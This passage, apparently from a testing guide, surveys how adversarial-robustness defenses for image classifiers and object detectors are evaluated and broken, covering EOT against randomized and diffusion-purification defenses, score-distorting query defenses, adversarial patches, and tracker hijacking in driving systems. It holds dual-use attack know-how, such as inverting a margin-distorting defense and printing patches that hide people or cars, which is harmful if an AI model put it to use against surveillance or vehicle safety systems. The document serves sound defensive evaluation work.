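| Wrong and accepted | 50 | 60 | 420 | 10 |
| Rejected | 50 | 810 | 250 | 930 |

Of 1,000 inputs, the system accepts and wrongly answers 6 percent under the fixed attack and 42 percent under the adaptive attack that seeks wrong answers. Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy also counts an input as a failure if the system rejects its unaltered version, so a system that rejects everything can't get a perfect score. If 30 of the 50 false alarms on unaltered inputs are not already among the 420 failures under the adaptive attack, the total is 450 failures and robust accuracy is 55 percent.

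That score counts rejecting an altered input as a success, which is reasonable if an analyst can take over. If refusing to answer harms the mission, the last column matters more. The attacker can stop the system from giving a correct answer on 940 of the 1,000 inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 6 percent. It may be lower, since the other attack may succeed on some of the remaining 60.

Chen and colleagues found this problem in a digit classifier. The classifier rejected only 1.82 percent of unaltered images and had 75.5 percent robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, counting rejections of altered images as successes. But for 99.3 percent of the test images, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to force a rejection.

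They propose penalizing rejections according to the size *r* of the change. One version counts a rejection as a full error up to a set size and as no error beyond it. Another uses a penalty of (1 − *r*/ε)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is now a number the buyer chooses. With *t* = 1, a rejection forced by a change of a quarter of ε counts as 0.75 of an error, and one that takes the full ε counts as zero. They reason that a system should cope with small changes, while large ones may make a correct answer impossible. A buyer who can't tolerate any refusal should count every forced rejection as a full error.

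To measure forced rejections, the tester has to run a separate attack that raises the detector's score. This attack has only one objective, so ordinary PGD is a reasonable starting point.

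## Randomized, ensemble and changing defenses

A randomized defense changes its computation from one query to the next, for example by rotating each image through a random angle before classifying it. An attacker's change to the image that works at one angle may fail at another. Ensembles combine several models, and moving-target defenses switch between them, so an attacker has to fool more than one. Attackers have beaten most of these defenses by averaging over the models or the random choices, which takes more computation.

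### Expectation over transformation

Suppose the defense draws a transformation *t* at random from a distribution *T* and classifies the transformed image. With EOT, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all possible draws. Changing the image doesn't affect which transformation the defense draws, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues point out:

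$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L(f(t(x)),y) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)),y)$$

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws *m* transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean.

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw then has the right sign only about 54 percent of the time. The standard deviation of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 1 and the right sign 84 percent of the time. With 400 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the sign is right 98 percent of the time. The randomness therefore mostly increases the amount of computation the attacker needs.

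Averaging finds images that fool the model on many draws. If no such image exists within the limit ε, the attack fails because the defense is effective.

Ordinary PGD already does some averaging, because each step uses one new draw. In the example, a pixel moves the right way on 54 percent of steps. After 1,000 steps, the right moves outnumber the wrong ones by about 80, give or take 32, so the pixel has almost certainly drifted the right way. The steps must be small enough that the pixel doesn't repeatedly hit the limit.

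Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on five randomized defenses, using one random draw per attack step. The attacks still succeeded between 96.1 and 100 percent of the time. For random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations per image were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. Gao and colleagues conclude that averaging gradients over many random draws (EOT) helps only against defenses with a lot of randomness, and that most published defenses have too little randomness to stop even plain PGD.

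### Random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) uses much more randomness, applying many image transformations in random order. Its developers reported a 24-fold gain in robust accuracy over earlier defenses. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested it on photographs in ten classes, with ε = 16/255.

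The developers had used BPDA, with a small neural network standing in for each transformation, which left accuracy at 52.32 percent. Ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient left it at 36.49 percent, and using exact gradients wherever they existed left it at 25.24 percent. The stand-in networks imitated the transformations poorly because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. They could not reproduce a crop, for example, which moves pixels much further.

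Sitawarin and colleagues then built the most robust defense they could from transformations with usable gradients, and tuned its settings automatically.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ten-class photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The improved attack averages the model's raw scores over the draws and then computes the margin, instead of averaging the losses. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Momentum alone lowered accuracy on the photographs to 23 percent, and the other two changes together lowered it to 51 percent. AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops at the first misclassification, which may be due to a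 lucky draw.

On CIFAR-10, the improved attack gained little over ordinary EOT, and the defense kept about 30 percent accuracy. But adversarial training without randomness kept 45 to 47 percent.

Using too few draws makes the attack's direction noisier, so the defense looks better than it is. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered a defense's accuracy by 5.82 points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at both 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.34 of those points. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), by contrast, going from 5 to 10 draws strengthened the attacks only slightly. A tester should therefore keep doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. Even then, a better attack objective may lower it further, as it did for Sitawarin and colleagues.

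Gao and colleagues also identify a trade-off in defenses that do have enough randomness. Random transformations lower the classifier's accuracy, so developers retrain it on transformed images to recover that accuracy. But as the classifier learns to ignore the transformations, they protect it less.

They prove this for a toy classifier whose input is a single number, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 0.5, their formulas give these results:

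| Stage | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defense seems to help a little until the developer restores the accuracy. The usual measure is in the middle column, and by that measure the defense never helps in this example.

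### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification removes noise in dozens of small steps. Computing an exact gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a tester has. The DiffPure paper avoided this with the adjoint method, whose gradients are exact in theory but can be poor in practice because the method relies on a numerical solver.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed the gradient through a shorter chain that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38 percent with the adjoint method and 46.84 percent with the shorter chain. For another purifier, GDMP, accuracy was 75.59 percent under BPDA and 24.06 percent under the new attack. AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 63.60 percent, so Lee and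 Kim recommend PGD with EOT, which they ran with 20 draws and 200 steps.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the code behind earlier tests:

- Standard attack packages ran the draws one at a time, which kept the number of draws low. Running them in parallel allowed up to 128.
- Rounding made the time steps in the gradient calculation differ slightly from those in the purification.
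- Some code did not reuse the same random noise when computing the gradient, which matters for purifiers whose later steps depend on that noise.
- Some purifiers use the original image to guide the denoising, and earlier code left this guidance out of the gradient. Certain recent purifiers start from pure noise and depend on the image only through guidance, so the attack lost its whole signal.

After fixing these errors, Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19 percent. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because they purified each image several times and counted any misclassification as a success for the attacker. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness, but they then reduced accuracy under the vote to about zero by making smooth changes across many neighboring pixels. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0 percent for two standard purifiers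 under this attack, though its own purifier kept much higher accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel, so these results are not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether EOT suits these defenses. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all purifications mixes conflicting gradients, and their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues found that this refinement weakened the attack once the gradients were correct. They attribute this to the diffusion model itself being a neural network, which an ordinary gradient attack can steer into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong.

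### Ensembles and moving targets

If an ensemble averages the scores of five models, its gradient is the average of their gradients. An attacker can compute it exactly with five times the computation needed for one model. The ensemble is robust only if few input changes fool most of its members at once, but adversarial examples often transfer between models.

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He and colleagues, showed that combining detectors did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) reduced an ensemble's accuracy to zero even though its members had been trained to differ from one another.

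Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defense, gave one network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. A re-evaluation the same year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, traced much of the defense's apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by the noise and the way it combined predictions. Tramèr and colleagues had already concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless the design has a principled reason for it.

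Moving-target defenses use one model or path at a time. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes a network that switches randomly between internal paths. Its developers tested it with EOT over ten draws and with attacks computed on a single frozen path. The frozen-path attack is weaker in principle because it ignores every other path. If a defense switches among only a few models, the tester can include all of them at every step of the attack. An image that fools three out of five models has a 60 percent chance of working on one try and a 94 percent chance of working at least once in three tries.

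### Defenses against repeated queries

Some defenses are designed for attackers who can only query the model. These attackers often track the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, and keep any change to the image that lowers it. A defense can mislead them by returning scores that give a false margin but leave the label unchanged.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the values within each. With τ = 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1, and a true margin of 1 as 5. The attacker therefore discards changes that help. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested AAA on the image classifier RegNet-Y. Accuracy was 79.9 percent under the ordinary Square Attack, but fell to 17.5 percent when the attack switched between lowering and raising the reported margin each time it got stuck.

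Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense, alternates between two distortions in thin strips, so that neither direction is reliable. Let *u* be the true margin's position within its interval, from 0 to 1, and *r* the reported position. The defense uses one of two formulas:

$$r = h+(1-h)\,u \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = h-h\,u$$

where *h* is a fixed setting, 0.3 in the tests. The lowest accuracy under any of four search tactics was 66.3 percent on RegNet-Y. But the tactic that produced this figure left 61.5 percent even with no defense, while the ordinary Square Attack left 3.1 percent. The result therefore owes a lot to the weakness of the attack.

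A tester who knows τ and *h* can recover the true margin from each answer and run the ordinary attack. The rising formula gives only values of at least *h*, and the falling formula gives only values of at most *h*, so the reported position shows which one applies. If *h* is 0.3 and the reported position is 0.65, the rising formula applies and *u* is 0.35/0.7, or 0.5. If the reported position is 0.15, the falling formula applies and *u* is 0.15/0.3, also 0.5. None of the four tactics that Fu and colleagues tested recovered the margin this way.

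The 2026 gradient-confusion defense also distorts scores, but the distortion is harder to undo because it is computed from the model's own gradients. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that two adaptive attacks succeeded 24.04 and 30.12 percent of the time, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The first attack averaged ten answers to the same query, but those answers are identical because the defense has no randomness. The ordinary Square Attack with a per-pixel limit succeeded 33.83 percent of the time against the same model. If the adaptive attacks used the same per-pixel limit, both were weaker than the attack they modified.

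Neither proposal changes the model's labels, so neither hinders attackers who use only labels or who prepare images on a substitute model. Stateful detectors can limit attackers who use only labels, but not those who prepare images on a substitute model.

### Hiding the seed and hiding the scheme

Randomized defenses depend on a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. In white-box testing, the tester knows the possible transformations and their probabilities, but the seed for the next query can remain secret. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle because a seed is small and replaceable.

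Hiding the transformations themselves is much riskier, because designs leak. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding them and claims that this secrecy makes the attack by Athalye and colleagues "void".

Some secrets fall between these cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines models built like Magika, which reads only selected bytes of a file. Hiding the positions of those bytes made attacks much harder to transfer from the public version. The study also considers an attacker who estimates the hidden positions and then trains more models to match. A buyer should ask how easily an attacker could estimate such a setting and whether changing it requires retraining the model.

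Attacks on diffusion purification depend heavily on the random seed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the changes an attack produced under different random settings. An attack computed on some random draws is therefore a transfer attack on the next one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact draws and concluded that these defenses mainly evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove the adversarial change.

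Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they fixed DiffPure's seed, its accuracy under attack fell only from 88 to 67 percent. Rotating among three seeds gave the same accuracy as full randomness. However, they used DiffPure's published code and the PGD attack from AutoAttack, a combination that probably suffers from the weak gradients Lee and Kim found, so the 67 percent is likely too high.

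### Repetitions, scoring and the source of randomness

For a randomized defense, the test plan must define what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an altered image fools the model on 30 percent of random draws. If the tester runs the image once, the attack has a 30 percent chance of success. If the system takes a majority vote over 100 draws, the attack almost never succeeds. If the attacker gets ten tries and needs only one success, the attack succeeds 97 percent of the time.

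Lucas and colleagues call the attacker's advantage from repeated tries the "Nag Factor". A model that classifies an image correctly with probability *p* on each try does so on all *N* tries with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. For example, two systems might each be 95 percent accurate in a single run under attack, but one always fails on the same 5 images out of 100, while the other fails 5 percent of the time on every image. After 20 tries per image, the first is still 95 percent accurate, while the second has classified only about 36 percent of the images correctly on every try.

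The number of tries a test should allow an attacker depends on how the buyer will use the system. Wang and colleagues typically allow ten, as for a login page that then blocks the user, but Kassis and colleagues object that a spammer can retry without limit. *Stochastic Security* (2020) instead argues that an attack should count only if it fools the average over many draws. That is reasonable if the deployed system averages over that many. A vendor that votes over 100 draws in the test but only 5 in deployment, to save time, has delivered a different defense from the one tested.

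The tester also needs enough repetitions to measure rare failures. If an image survives ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

While building the attack, the tester needs to be able to set the seed and replay the draws, to find bugs and to compute the gradient with the same noise as the purification. Lucas and colleagues suggest also testing a fixed-seed version, because its repeatable answers are easier to check. The final test should use the generator in the delivered device. If the device restarts from the same seed each time it is switched on, an enemy who captures one can predict the draws of the others.

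## Defenses against adversarial patches in object detectors

Attacks that slightly alter every pixel usually require access to the image file. An adversary facing a camera can more easily change the scene by placing an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern, on or near an object. The patch's pixels can take any value, so its size and position limit the attack, rather than a small bound ε on the change to each pixel.

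### What a detector outputs

An object detector returns a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the detector reports only boxes above a chosen confidence (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, *ObjectSeeker*, 2022). A hiding patch lowers the confidence for a real object until its box disappears. Other patches make the detector report an object that isn't there.

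A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, which in the defense results below means an overlap of at least 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 30 pixels sideways from the other, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, for an overlap of 0.54.

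Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes precision over the whole range of recall. If there are several classes, testers average AP across them.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), an early attack, used a printed patch to hide the people carrying it from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) also describes a digital patch that cut YOLO's average precision (AP) from 65.70 to 0.02 percent and need not touch the objects it hides. Newer detectors are also vulnerable. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that YOLOv9 had an AP of 6.95 percent under attack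 on INRIA, a set of photographs of people.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) demonstrated printed patches against a car detector, including a design that surrounds the car. The patches' effect varied with light, weather, season and distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) extended the work to aircraft.

### Smoothing high-contrast regions

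Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) damps regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that a patch has more visible texture than its surroundings. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) argued that BPDA would have little effect when limited to a patch covering about 2 percent of the image. But when *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) included the smoothing in the gradient calculation, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from about 70 to about 10 percent. An attacker can also penalize roughness while designing the patch, as *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out.

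A newer filter, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), measures contrast at several scales and blurs any region where it exceeds a threshold. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, its developers Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked it with a low-contrast patch whose pixel values stayed within a band 0.17 wide. On INRIA, this digital attack lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, from 96.34 to 58.78 percent.

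Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for low-contrast changes. With an adversarially trained detector behind the filter, AP under the same attack was 92.71 percent. The strongest of three adaptive attacks lowered it to 88.00 percent. That attack added a contrast penalty to the usual loss, with the weight fixed at 1, so tuning the weight might lower AP further.

### Finding and masking the patch

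Segment and Complete (SAC), from Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, works in three steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch.
2. A second procedure looks for squares of permitted sizes that roughly match the marked pixels, and adds them to the mask.
3. The system blacks out the mask and runs the detector on the result.

The second step guarantees that the mask covers the whole patch if the patch is a square of a listed size and the network's error is within a set tolerance. For example, a patch 100 pixels square has 10,000 pixels. If the network misses 2,000 of them and wrongly marks 500 others, the error is 2,500 out of 10,000, or 25 percent, so the guarantee holds if the tolerance is at least 25 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the network is mostly right, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent.

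Liu and colleagues tested digital patches 100 pixels square on Faster R-CNN, using everyday photographs (COCO) and overhead images (xView).

| Data | Defense | AP, no attack | AP, fixed attack | AP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| COCO | LGS | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| COCO | SAC | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| xView | None | 27.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| xView | LGS | 19.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
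| xView | SAC | 27.2% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

SAC lost only about one point when the attack became adaptive. All the patch sizes tested were on SAC's list, though its developers also reported good results for circles and other shapes.

Later results are less favorable. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypass SAC. *IAP* (2025) describes a barely visible patch that had a 100 percent success rate against SAC on an image classifier, compared with 11.6 percent for the best of the other patches tested. SAC can also miss unfamiliar patches that were not designed to defeat it. Retraining SAC on a broad collection of patches that excluded one such type raised AP on that type from 4.17 to 71.29 percent.

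Small objects are another difficulty. PAD, which uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to find patches, did badly against non-adaptive patches on high-resolution driving scenes in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). On one dataset, the attack succeeded 38.37 percent of the time without PAD and 50.68 percent with it. PAD often missed the patch and sometimes masked buildings. Aerial images, where a vehicle may cover only a few pixels, could cause similar problems.

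### Getting a gradient through the mask

Masking creates a special problem for the attacker's gradient. Let *q* be the segmentation network's estimate that a pixel *x* belongs to a patch. The system computes

$$\hat x = x\,(1-M), \qquad M = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the mask covers the whole patch, every patch pixel becomes black whatever its original value, and the gradient is zero.

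The simplest form of BPDA ignores the mask when computing the gradient. This is a poor approximation here because a blacked-out patch looks nothing like the original. The resulting gradient points toward fooling the detector but carries no information about how to escape the mask. A better method uses the slope of *q* in place of the slope of *M*. The attack can then lower *q* gradually, for example from 0.8 to 0.7, until *q* drops below 0.5 and the patch reappears.

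Liu and colleagues used this method on SAC's thresholds. When they also approximated SAC's search for a suitable tolerance, the attack usually became weaker, by as much as 7.3 points of AP. A smoother approximation of the shape-completion step also did worse, although it had seemed better in theory. A tester should therefore try several approximations before concluding that a masking defense works.

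### Reconstructing the image

Some defenses fill in the suspicious region instead of blacking it out. Jedi assumes that a patch is more disordered than a natural scene, so it measures how disordered the pixels are in each part of the image. It then uses a neural network to complete the outline of the suspicious area and fills that area in. IAP's barely visible patches also got past Jedi when it was defending a classifier.

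*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) reports excellent resistance to BPDA for another defense of this kind, again on a classifier. However, the same attack lowered the accuracy of LGS by only about seven points, although the 2020 study had already reduced it to about 10 percent. The networks and patches differed, but the attack was probably too weak to test the new defense, since it barely affected one that was already broken.

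### Masking with a proof

ObjectSeeker tries to remove the patch without locating it. It divides the image with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines, blacks out everything on one side of a line, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. It repeats this for both sides of every line, so 30 lines in each direction require 120 runs, plus one on the full image. If one of these masks covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object, the attacker can't influence that detection.

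The system then merges duplicate boxes, which an attacker might exploit to remove a good one. Xiang and colleagues prove that the final output still covers more than a share *T* of the true object if

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

Here |*b*| is the area of the true box, |*b<sub>m</sub>*| is the area of the box found on the masked image, and |*b<sub>m</sub>* \ *b*| is the area of the part of that box outside the true box. The setting τ controls how readily the system discards duplicates. With τ = 0.6, a box that lies inside the object and covers half of it guarantees more than 30 percent coverage (0.5 × 0.6). This may be enough to warn of a vehicle but not to locate it precisely.

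The proof holds for every adaptive attack that meets its conditions, so the buyer must specify the patch's possible sizes, shapes and positions. The main version assumes a single patch, and two patches in opposite corners defeat it because no single mask covers both. The proof also covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker may still be able to make the detector report objects that aren't there.

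An earlier system, DetectorGuard (2021), guarantees that it will either detect an object or raise an alert. An attacker who only wants to cause alerts could still succeed. According to Xiang and colleagues, the guarantee held for only about 30 percent of objects in one dataset and 10 percent in COCO, even for a patch occupying 1 percent of the image and far from the object. ObjectSeeker's guarantee held for two to six times as many objects.

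### Which defenses kept some value

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 11 defenses, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They first tested the defenses on 94 types of digital patch designed against undefended detectors. Average AP for people was 30.74 percent without a defense and about 76 percent with each of the three best defenses, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected detection best, so a vendor's figure for how many patches a defense finds is a poor substitute for AP on the objects themselves. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

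Under adaptive attacks, PAD held up best, and DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi were also relatively robust. The researchers attribute PAD's result to the difficulty of optimizing through its large model, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Both explanations are consistent with gradient masking, so a stronger attack might break either defense. The robustness of Jedi and Zmask is more credible because suppressing the traits they look for also weakens the patch. Zmask, for example, looks for unusually strong activity inside the network.

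Zhang and colleagues published adaptive results for several of the same defenses on Faster R-CNN. All the attacks were digital. The patch results use INRIA, and the clothing results use computer-rendered people wearing a repeating pattern. Without an attack, AP on INRIA was 91 to 96 percent in every row.

| Defense | Patch, ordinary detector | Patch, adversarially trained detector | Clothing, ordinary detector | Clothing, adversarially trained detector |
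|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99% | 55.46% | 0.21% | 29.08% |
| LGS | 24.76% | 63.27% | 3.91% | 44.63% |
| SAC | 57.72% | 55.46% | 0.25% | 26.05% |
| Jedi | 64.40% | 72.04% | 2.30% | 28.59% |
| NAPGuard | 47.00% | 82.13% | 2.17% | 27.57% |
| ASD | 58.78% | 88.00% | 15.86% | 70.08% |

Jedi helped against the patch with both detectors but barely helped against clothing, where the pattern covers most of the person. ASD with adversarial training did best in this table, though its AP fell to 54.64 percent against camouflage clothing. The figures for SAC and Jedi may be too high because the attacks on them used the simplest form of BPDA.

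Training detectors on adversarial patches is also only a partial defense. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between designing patches and retraining YOLOv10. The retrained detectors were more robust, but newer patches still reduced their performance.

### Printed patches

A printed patch has to work across different distances, angles and lighting. Attackers therefore optimize its average effect over random changes in size, rotation and brightness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Even so, some patches work only when fully visible to the camera, according to *DePatch* (2024), so a printed attack may fail because of the patch rather than the defense.

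Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared digital and printed patches on an undefended YOLOv3 detector. In the digital tests, strips around a car lowered the detector's confidence by 85.51 percent and a roof patch lowered it by 72.59 percent. In printed tests on parked cars in sunlight, seen from about 40 meters up, the roof patch did better, lowering confidence by 75 and 71 percent in two tests, compared with 57 and 25 percent for the strips. In a car park seen from 60 meters, roof patches in sunlight lowered confidence by 49 and 25 percent.

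The reversal depends partly on the measure. The roof patch was already slightly stronger by AP in the digital test, where it lowered AP to 5.98 percent, compared with 7.46 percent for the strips. The result for simulated weather also depends partly on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that including simulated weather in the design didn't help, but the patches designed with it lowered AP further in every position.

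A random pattern on the roof also cut digital AP, from 56.22 to 20.01 percent. A test of printed patches needs a random pattern as a control, because comparing patched cars only with bare ones mixes the effect of the patch's design with the effect of covering the roof.

Trials with printed patches are costly, so they tend to be small. Woo and Lee's 7,351 frames, at 25 per second, are less than five minutes of video of three cars. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, five light levels and various angles, but took only 540 frames, or 18 per patch. PAD did worse than many other defenses in that test because it often mistook people for patches. Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report false objects. SAC reduced the attack's success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 percent, or from 11 photographs to 3.

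None of these printed tests used a patch designed against the defense being tested. Designing the attack against the defense can make a large difference. In videos of people wearing the repeating pattern, which had been designed against an undefended detector, Zhang and colleagues measured an AP of 99.01 percent for the adversarially trained detector without any filter. Under the digital attack designed against the trained detector, its AP was 29.08 percent.

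A practical compromise is to run the adaptive attacks digitally, then print a few of the strongest patches of different kinds.

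## Attacks on the whole chain from sensor to decision

A vehicle or drone doesn't act directly on the boxes that an object detector reports. Other components process the image before the detector receives it and interpret the boxes afterwards, so an attack that fools the detector may have no effect on the mission. A typical chain has these parts:

- sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points;
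- image processing, which crops, resizes and corrects each picture;
- a detector, which finds objects in each frame;
- a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving;
- fusion, which combines the data from different sensors, before or after detection;
- a planner, which chooses a path and speed for the steering and brakes to follow;
- often a human operator, who watches the output and can step in.

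Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, review 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and note that each stage relies on the output of the previous one, so an early error can cause a collision. But later stages also correct errors, for example when a tracker fills in a missed detection. Testing the detector alone can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

### Image processing

Suppose a system shrinks each camera image by keeping every fourth pixel in both directions, so only one pixel in 16 reaches the detector. The system looks robust against an attacker who doesn't know this, because the shrinking discards most of the attacker's changes. But an attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change only those, which makes the attack harder to notice.

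Keeping the resizing method secret offers little protection. An attacker who can query the system can test for a particular method by changing only the pixels it would discard and checking whether the output changes. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recommends including the processing steps in the attack's optimization. Resizing usually has a usable gradient, and BPDA can handle steps that don't, such as rounding.

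### Tracking

Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, so trackers wait before dropping it. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row, and an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of hiding the object in each frame. The chance that the attack hides the object in all ten frames of a given run is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent.

But the attacker may have more than one chance. The probability of at least one run of ten misses is about 70 percent over 20 frames and about 87 percent over 30 frames, which is one second of ordinary video. Real frames also aren't independent. If the attack always works in nine out of ten lighting conditions and never in the tenth, it also succeeds on 90 percent of ten-frame runs. A tester therefore can't work out the effect on the tracker from the average success rate per frame.

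Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied a tracker with settings recommended for video at 30 frames per second. It drops an object after 60 missed frames and starts tracking a new one after six detections in a row. They estimate that simply hiding an object from this tracker requires a success rate of over 98 percent per frame (59/60). If frames are independent, this estimate is too low, because an attack with that rate would succeed on all 60 frames only 36 percent of the time.

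Their own attack, tracker hijacking, exploits how the tracker predicts motion. It works as follows:

1. A patch on the object makes the detector lose the true box and report a false one, shifted slightly to one side.
2. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker treats it as the same object and concludes that the object is moving sideways.
3. The attack stops, and the detector finds the object in its true position again.
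4. The tracker's prediction has moved too far away to match the true box. The false track can continue for up to 60 frames, and the real object stays untracked until the detector has found it in six frames.

The attacker wants the largest shift δ that the tracker will still accept:

$$\max_{\delta}\; M(d+\delta,\,k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(d+\delta,\,k)\le\lambda$$

Here *d* is the true box, *k* is the existing track, *M* measures the mismatch between the two, and λ is the largest mismatch the tracker allows. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a patch affects nearby parts of the image most easily.

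On 20 video clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. One frame was enough in 30 to 50 percent of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections relative to its own predictions. However, Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand and added the patches digitally. They also counted an attack as successful when the true box no longer matched any track, without testing how a planner would respond. When the attack makes a car appear to move out of the way, the real car is missing from the tracker's output for only about 0.2 seconds.

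### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs make a car run them. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often four detectors detected the signs at each distance. They then fed detections at those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls for steering and braking.

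The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates between 5.2 and 71.2 percent per frame. None caused a violation at speeds where the car stopped for an unaltered sign. The attacks worked best at long range, where the sign appears small. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 meters to brake. Between 15 and 20 meters from the sign, one attacked detector still found it in 90.4 percent of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

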